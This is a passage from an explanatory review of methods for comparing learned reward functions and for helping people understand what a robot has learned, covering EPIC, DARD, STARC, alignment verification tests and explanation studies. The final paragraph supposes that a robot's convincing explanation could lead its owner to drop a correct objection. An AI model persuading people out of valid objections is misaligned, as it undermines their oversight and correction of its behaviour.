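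EPIC predicted policy performance better in experiments than this bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze where a point must get around a wall. A reward learned from comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and a new policy trained on it scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new policies trained on them scored −27 and −31. The distances also predicted which rewards would work in a second maze with the wall moved.

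The policies trained alongside the two bad rewards scored about −5, so anyone who watched only those policies would have concluded that the rewards were fine.

### DARD and STARC: taking the world into account

EPIC pairs states at random, including pairs that no single step could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The data used to learn a reward contains no such step, so the reward's value there is arbitrary, and EPIC includes that value in its averages.

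DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) uses a model of how the world responds to actions. It averages over steps that could follow from s or s′ instead of over random pairs, then computes the same correlation. One term still includes slightly unrealistic steps, but none that jump between unrelated states.

On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, Wulfe and colleagues tested two learned rewards, one trained directly on reward values and the other on comparisons. Policies trained with the first scored 82, about the same as policies trained with the true reward, while policies trained with the second scored 33. The EPIC distance to the true reward was nevertheless smaller for the second reward (0.165) than for the first (0.182). The DARD distance ranked them correctly, with 0.064 for the second and 0.050 for the first.

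DARD works badly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then outweighs the differences. This happens in robotics when the steps are short and the reward changes smoothly. An arm that updates its motion many times a second barely changes its distance from a laptop in one step, so DARD may work poorly for the coffee task.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances with three stages. They first put each reward into a standard form, for example with

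c(R)(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

where V is the total reward the robot can expect from a state under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. This removes shaping. It also removes a second kind of harmless difference, which arises when an action has random outcomes. Suppose a cup set down on a wobbly stool stays upright 90% of the time. A reward of 1 for staying upright and −9 for tipping over averages zero, so it gives the robot the same reason to use the stool as a reward of zero for both outcomes. That holds only while the odds stay the same. The second stage divides each standardised reward by its overall size, and the third measures the distance between the results.

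A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large distance means that some policy change would increase the learned reward but greatly reduce the person's own reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC guarantees neither bound.

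They also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments.

| Distance | Differences it ignores | Depends on how the world responds | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale, shaping | No | 0.778 |
| DARD | Scale, shaping | Yes | 0.782 |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, averaging over outcomes | Yes | 0.856 |

STARC looks like the best choice for a known environment. EPIC does not depend on the environment, so it is still useful for a robot that will move to a different home, where the same action may have different results. STARC is hard to estimate accurately outside small environments. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 when it should have been 0, compared with 1.71 for exactly opposite rewards. The order was right, so the estimates could rank candidate rewards, but a single value would be hard to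 interpret.

All three need a true reward to compare with. Researchers have one in a simulator because they wrote it, but a person who wants coffee has no such function to give them. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a large set of human data and measuring other rewards against that. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, a reward 0.2 from the stand-in is at most 0.3 from the true one. But confirming the 0.1 also requires the true reward. They also suggest grouping similar rewards learned by different methods, since a large group is more likely to be right. This helps only if the methods make different mistakes. If none of them can measure closeness to the laptop, they may all learn a reward that sends the cup over it.

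### A driving test for robots

Someone who only wants to know whether a robot is safe to use doesn't need an exact distance. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose something like a driving test: a few questions that any robot must answer correctly. They call a robot's policy aligned to within ε if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

where V*(s) is the most reward anyone could earn from there, by the person's standards, and V(s) is what the robot's policy earns.

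The test is simplest when the robot and the person use the same features and the robot always maximises its own weighted sum of them. Each question offers the robot a choice between two trajectories, and each correct answer rules out some of the weights it might have. In the coffee example, the first question could be whether the robot prefers path B to path A. A robot that wrongly rewards long paths, with weights of +2.5 on length and 0 on closeness, passes. The second question is a choice between a short path and a long one with the laptop removed, and that robot fails. Any robot that passes both penalises length, and penalises closeness more than 0.57 times as heavily as length. This is enough to choose correctly between A and B, but a desk with a longer detour would need another question.

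Brown and colleagues start with every comparison that matters for the person's best policy and remove the redundant ones. In a grid world with a goal, water and ordinary ground, two questions were enough to verify any robot: whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering about, and whether it prefers ground to water. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, an exact guarantee is impossible, because a robot that acts partly at random may do something else next time.

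People can't usually write down their weights, so the researchers also built tests from people's choices. In a driving simulator with simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. A first attempt with real people's choices, in a pilot study, reached 72% accuracy, which is far too low to certify a car.

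The weak point is the assumption that the robot and the person share the same features. A robot that avoids wooden bowls instead of laptops would pass both coffee questions if a bowl stood beside the laptop in the first question. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to methods, such as those of Bobu and her colleagues, that let a robot detect a missing feature and ask the person to teach it.

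### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A driving test gives a pass or a fail, which is little help to an engineer who is still adjusting a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure partial agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which needs only a person's ranking of some behaviours. The reward function ranks the same behaviours by their total reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings:

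coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. This measure is a version of Kendall's τ, the score from −1 to 1 that *Robometer* used to check its ranking of attempts.

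In the paper's example, a car earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its average reward is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

| Rank | Reward function | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success (10) | Success |
| 2 | 10% risk of a crash (4) | Staying parked |
| 3 | Staying parked (0) | 10% risk of a crash |
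| 4 | Crash (−50) | Crash |

The four options form six pairs, and the person's ranking differs from the reward's on one of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. One way to fix the mismatch is to keep success worth 10 points and set the crash penalty above 90, which puts the risky option below staying parked.

The coefficient weights every pair equally, even though some swaps have worse consequences than others. A reward that swapped the safe drive and staying parked would also score 0.67, as would one that swapped the risky option and the certain crash. With all four options available, a car using the first reward would always stay parked, while a car using the second would still choose the safe drive.

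Scaling the reward never changes the coefficient. Shaping leaves it unchanged only if the behaviours in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Otherwise, shaping can favour one behaviour just because of where it began.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. For each pair, they tried to pick the function that matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories.

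| Help given | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

The gains in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the savings in time were not. The times also leave out the work of ranking the trajectories. The researchers ranked them by how long the agent avoided hunger, rather than having a human expert rank them, and then used the same measure to decide which reward had trained the better policies. This gave the coefficient an advantage it wouldn't have with a real expert whose ranking was inconsistent or incomplete.

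*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up, dealt with part of this problem. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander and chose the better landing in each. Another 11 practitioners then set the eight weights of a reward function. All of them could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). People who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower. The groups were tiny, and the control group's average and standard error are what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. It is still striking that the coefficient helped people who already had the information it summarizes.

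Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards to maximise it automatically. Counting pairs gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow, so they replaced the count with a smooth function:

loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α · (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and α sets how sharply the function distinguishes them. The label y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The loss for one pair cannot exceed 2. If the learned reward has a pair in the wrong order by 10 points and α is 1, this loss is about 2 and hardly changes when the reward is adjusted slightly. The usual Bradley-Terry loss is about 10 and still decreases as the error shrinks. Training with the new loss therefore does little to correct the reward on comparisons it strongly contradicts.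 This is useful if the person clicked the wrong video, but harmful if the person was right and the reward was badly wrong.

Rewards trained this way did about as well as those trained with the usual loss on Lunar Lander and two other simulated tasks, with no significant differences in the main results. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they produced faster laps (270.7 seconds against 277.7), but the labels came from lap times rather than people's judgement. Once training has maximised the coefficient on a set of comparisons, a high score on that set is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right, so the engineer needs new comparisons to check it.

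### Scoring what the robot does

A robot's owner cares about what it does, so the most direct measure is regret, which is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour by the person's own standards. Normalized reward, the 0-to-1 score from the FLEX experiments, makes tasks with different scales comparable, but it depends heavily on which behaviour counts as the worst.

Suppose the robot can also take a very wide detour, with length 2.0 and zero closeness to the laptop. The last column adds a fourth possibility, where the robot knocks the laptop off the desk and receives a reward of −12.

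| Path | Person's reward | Regret | Normalized reward, three paths | Normalized reward, with the knocked-off laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, around the laptop | −1.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very wide detour | −2.0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| A, over the laptop | −2.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Carrying coffee over the laptop gets a normalized reward of 0 if it is the worst behaviour considered, but 0.90 if the list also includes a disastrous one. So a normalized reward of 0.90 means little unless the researchers report what they counted as the worst behaviour. Regret doesn't depend on the worst behaviour, but it doubles if every reward weight doubles, so regrets from different tasks aren't comparable. Both measures require the person's true reward, and neither separates errors in the learned reward from errors in planning.

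Ratings don't require a true reward, because the person compares the robot's behaviour with what they want. They also capture problems a researcher's formula leaves out, such as unnerving arm movements. However, people can rate only the behaviour they see, and the tests of CMA-ES-IG suggested that their ratings may not reflect what the robot has learned. In many studies, the researchers chose the goal and showed it to participants, so the ratings measured how well the robot matched an assigned preference. Separate tests are needed to measure whether people can tell what a robot has learned.

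### Agreement on the wrong sample

Except for proofs that cover every state, all these measures depend on the situations tested. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how badly this dependence can mislead. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere in the maze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. They calculated the EPIC distance from the true reward for both Mirage and the reward learned from comparisons, using steps from three sources.

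| Source of the steps | Learned from comparisons | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| An expert heading for the goal | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.057 | 0.397 |

A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.6 for one trained on the reward learned from comparisons. Mirage still looks like the better reward when the data come only from random movement or only from the expert, because random movement rarely reaches the false goal and going there doesn't help the expert. The mixture does reach it, because the expert's moves get the point around the wall and the random moves then take it off course to the false goal.

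A ranking of trajectories has the same limitation. If none of the trajectories goes near the false goal, Mirage gets a perfect Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For the same reason, the learned rewards in Tien and colleagues' study predicted test comparisons well but still produced bad behaviour when used for training.

A varied sample helps. Muslimani and colleagues took trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that the behaviours differed in kind. In their small grid world, coefficients based on 12 such trajectories closely tracked those based on 1,200. A robot arm in a home can go wrong in many more ways, so 12 may be far too few. The most useful behaviours to add are probably those the robot produces after training on the reward under test, because training favours behaviour that exploits errors in the reward. This requires training a policy, which EPIC was meant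 to avoid, but the training can take place in a simulator, where a person can rank the results before the robot carries real coffee.

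## Showing people what the robot has learned

Someone teaching a robot at home usually has to judge what it has learned by watching it, which can be misleading. The person who pushed the coffee robot stopped once it took the right path, although its weight on closeness to the laptop was only −0.6 and theirs was −2. They would probably have continued if they had known. A person who doesn't realise that the robot has learned, on the other hand, will waste time by continuing to correct it or by refusing to leave it alone with the coffee.

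The person therefore needs a good estimate of the robot's reward function, just as the robot needs a good estimate of the person's. Sanneman and Shah argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people teach more efficiently if they can see what a robot has not understood. Fisac, Gates and colleagues model such teaching mathematically in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). In their model, people choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot accounts for this when interpreting those actions. But a teacher who is wrong about what the robot already believes may choose unhelpful examples.

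### Three scouts and a commander

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested alignment in both directions in a computer game. A human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts' four goals are saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. Only the commander can see how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100, and the scouts start by assuming 25% for each. In every round, each scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it.

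The scouts treat each answer as a noisily rational choice between plans that include the proposed route and plans that leave it out:

P(accept) = exp(β₁ θ·f_with) / [exp(β₁ θ·f_with) + exp(β₁ θ·f_without)]

Here θ holds the four percentages, and f_with and f_without measure how well the two sets of plans achieve each goal. As in the maximum entropy method, the gradient g compares what the commander chose with what the scouts expected.

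The scouts also learn from the answers the commander didn't give. Someone who says they like warm coffee probably doesn't want it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot". Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and the scouts assume that a helpful commander tends to pick the one that brings their estimate closest to the truth. The full update is

θ_new = θ + η · g(answer) + 2β₂η² · [g(answer) − average g]

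where η is the step size and β₂ sets how strongly the commander favours the most instructive answers. The average covers all eight combinations, weighted by how likely a helpful commander would be to choose each. Those probabilities depend on the true percentages, so the scouts use their estimate after the first part of the update as a stand-in.

Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose the routes that looked best under their current estimate, even though proposing a route they were unsure about might have drawn a more informative answer. If the scouts ignore the suspicious devices in all three proposed routes, the commander can tell that they undervalue the devices.

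The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups and analysed 45 from each. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a sentence on each route's main benefit, such as being in the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. The third also saw each route's drawbacks and how the scouts' priorities were changing. The table shows Kendall's τ between the scouts' final ranking of the four goals and the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

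| Explanation | Scouts' estimate of the commander's priorities (τ) | Commander's estimate of the scouts' priorities | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | No improvement during the game | 20.8 min |
| Brief | 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 min |
| Full | 0.5 | Improved, and best of the three | 32.3 min |

Explanations helped in both directions, although a τ of 0.5 is only moderate agreement for a list of four goals. The researchers also excluded 13 people as statistical outliers, which may have made the groups look more distinct.

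Commanders' better understanding of the scouts doesn't seem to be the main reason they taught better. A quarter of the way through, the groups' scouts already differed in how much they had learned, but it was only at the end that commanders with brief explanations estimated the scouts' priorities significantly better than commanders with none. Full explanations improved these estimates further than brief ones but didn't significantly increase how much the scouts learned. Brief explanations may have helped mainly by making each route easier to judge. Commanders also had few ways to use a deeper understanding, because there were only eight possible combinations of answers.

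### Choosing examples that reveal a reward

A robot can also explain its reward without words, by showing well-chosen behaviour. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, treat the viewer as someone doing inverse reinforcement learning on the robot. The viewer starts with many possible sets of weights and updates their belief after each example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) · P(example 1 | θ) · P(example 2 | θ) · …

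The robot has access to its own reward weights, so it can search for the scenes in which its best behaviour would most raise the probability the viewer assigns to those weights.

Suppose the coffee robot has weights of −1 on length and −2 on closeness, and the viewer knows the first but not the second. Going around the laptop always reduces closeness by 0.7, so the robot takes the detour if it adds at most 1.4 to the length.

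| Extra length of the detour | What the robot does | What a perfect viewer learns about the weight on closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Goes around | Below −0.57 |
| 1.3 | Goes around | Below −1.86 |
| 1.5 | Goes over the laptop | Above −2.14 |

The last two examples together place the weight between −2.14 and −1.86, and the first doesn't narrow that range. But a real viewer might not notice the difference between detours of 1.3 and 1.5.

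Huang and colleagues compared a perfect viewer with several approximate ones. A perfect viewer keeps only the sets of weights for which the example is exactly the best behaviour. An approximate viewer either keeps sets whose best behaviour is close enough to the example, or considers sets less likely as the difference grows, without ruling them out. "Close" could mean a similar reward, a similar physical path, or the same general strategy, such as merging behind another car.

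They tested these models with a simulated self-driving car and 161 people recruited online. After watching the examples, participants saw new traffic scenes and chose which of four paths the car would take. Their score combined accuracy with confidence, so a confident wrong answer lowered it more than a hesitant one. For the perfect viewer, the algorithm chose a single example, which was enough to rule out all the other weights. People did significantly better with examples chosen for a viewer who rules out weights only when they lead to a clearly different path (p = 0.025), but these examples were not significantly better than random scenes (p = 0.23).

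The variety of the examples mattered much more than their number. People who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They were worse at predicting merges behind another car than people who had seen no merging at all. Chosen examples beat random ones only after the researchers added examples to cover every strategy (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). In the coffee example, a robot that shows only detours may convince its owner that it will never carry a cup over the laptop.

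Their method also assumes that the viewer already knows which features the robot uses. If the robot is avoiding a wooden bowl next to the laptop, its owner may see the detours and conclude that it has learned to avoid the laptop.

### How much detail can people use?

Stating the features and weights directly would avoid some of this guesswork. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared direct statements of the reward with a range of other formats, including abstractions that group related features. Direct statements worked well regardless of the number of features, but complete or nearly complete information increased people's mental workload. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than the remaining formats did, and reduced workload when the reward was complex.

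*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) proposed four scores for agreement between a person's reward and a robot's. An analysis of people's results found that the scores measured two things: agreement on features and weights, and agreement on behaviour. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) lists this research as one of two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess alignment.

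Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one score of each kind. For the first, a person ranks the robot's features by importance, and the researchers break the ranking into pairs:

feature ranking = pairs in both rankings / pairs in either ranking

Suppose the coffee robot cares most about the laptop, then about length, then about the bowl. A person who swaps the last two gets two of the three pairs right. The two rankings contain four distinct pairs in total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. For the second score, the person draws the path they think the robot would consider best, and the researchers use the robot's reward function to calculate that path's normalized reward. The same person would probably draw path B, around the laptop, and score 1, since they can predict the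 robot's path on this desk despite misunderstanding its priorities.

Their study also measured the complexity and distortion of the explanations. Complexity is the number of bits an explanation gives about which feature is involved, and distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the explanation. Suppose closeness to a laptop or a phone has a weight of −2, closeness to a book has a weight of −0.5, and all three objects are equally common. Each explanation gives the average weight for every group.

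| Groups in the explanation | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Laptop and book; phone | 0.92 bits | 0.38 |
| Laptop and phone; book | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| Each object alone | 1.58 bits | 0 |

Grouping the electronics is simpler than listing every object and loses no information about the reward. The information bottleneck, an established method from information theory, automatically searches for such groupings by trading off their complexity against how much information they keep about the reward.

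Sanneman and colleagues showed people heat maps with different groupings, some deliberately unhelpful. The rewards belonged to squares on a grid in one experiment and to colours in the other. Each analysis included 45 people. The table gives rank correlations, and an asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

| Rewards | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best path | Complexity and workload |
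|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, changing smoothly | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Grid, random | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Colours, changing smoothly | −0.47* | Weak | 0.24 |
| Colours, changing in steps | −0.40* | Weak | 0.18 |

When the researchers pooled the results within each experiment and accounted for differences between people, workload did rise significantly with complexity in both. The best-path results probably differed because the grid's heat map lay on the squares people had to cross, whereas the colour map was separate from the task, so people had to work out for themselves what behaviour it implied. For the coffee robot, shading the area it avoids around the laptop might therefore work better than displaying a weight of −2. However, these experiments measured only understanding, and nobody had to teach the robot afterwards.

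### Naming what the robot is unsure about

Merker and colleagues asked twelve participants to teach a Franka arm by guiding it as it carried a mug. The participants were first told that the mug should stay upright, near the table, and away from people and electronics. The researchers combined these demonstrations with an earlier set that gave too little information about one feature, and measured the change in normalized reward.

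| Before the demonstrations | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| The robot only asked for help | −0.018 |
| The robot showed the path it currently thought best | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better than either alternative, though the gain was only about 2% of the full scale. After watching the robot's path, participants often misidentified the feature the robot had trouble with, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a few examples can mislead.

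The gain also depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the learning algorithm gave that feature more influence, on the assumption that the person was concentrating on it. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly.

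After the explanation, people mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and the other features varied more in their demonstrations. But the explanation seems to have helped largely because it gave the robot's algorithm information about what the person was attending to, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations were more informative. Explanations didn't significantly reduce workload, and participants liked them no more than watching the robot's path. The researchers also made sure the robot always named the right feature, whereas a real robot would sometimes direct its teacher's attention to the wrong one.

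### Knowing when to trust an update

After teaching a robot, people tend to assume that it has improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied whether showing people demonstrations could correct this assumption. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a small grid world over five rounds. After each round, the system proposed whichever of several pretrained policies best matched the corrections so far. The researchers told participants that the new policy could be worse than the old one.

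One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side in the scene they had just corrected, a random scene, or the scene where the two policies' scores differed most. People who saw this last comparison were significantly better at telling whether an update had helped or done harm, and their trust matched the agent's ability better.

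The usual scene can be a poor test of what the coffee robot has learned. If teaching changes its weight on closeness from −0.6 to −2, the robot goes around the laptop on the original desk both before and after teaching. On a desk where the detour adds 1.0 to the path length, it goes over the laptop before teaching and around it afterwards. Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing scene because they knew the true reward. A home robot has no access to that reward, but it could still look for scenes where its old and new behaviour differ most, and let the person judge.

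Trust alone is weak evidence that an explanation has worked. In Yuan and colleagues' game, trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, although understanding did. The scouts always reached their destination, so commanders had little reason to distrust them. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found in simulation that matching a robot's values to a person's matters for trust when the task is risky. In a study with people, adapting to their values during the task also increased trust when the robot started without a good estimate of them. That increase came from changing the robot's behaviour, which an explanation alone doesn't do.

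An explanation can also bring the robot and the person closer by changing the person's reward function. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) designed a system called SPEAR to do this by choosing explanations that fill gaps in it, so that the person acts more effectively. This is useful when the robot has information the person lacks, such as the fact that a cup is cracked. But if the robot has no feature for the laptop, its owner could drop a correct objection after hearing a convincing account of why the short path is best. The scouts couldn't persuade their commanders in this way, because the commanders' priorities stayed on the screen throughout the game.
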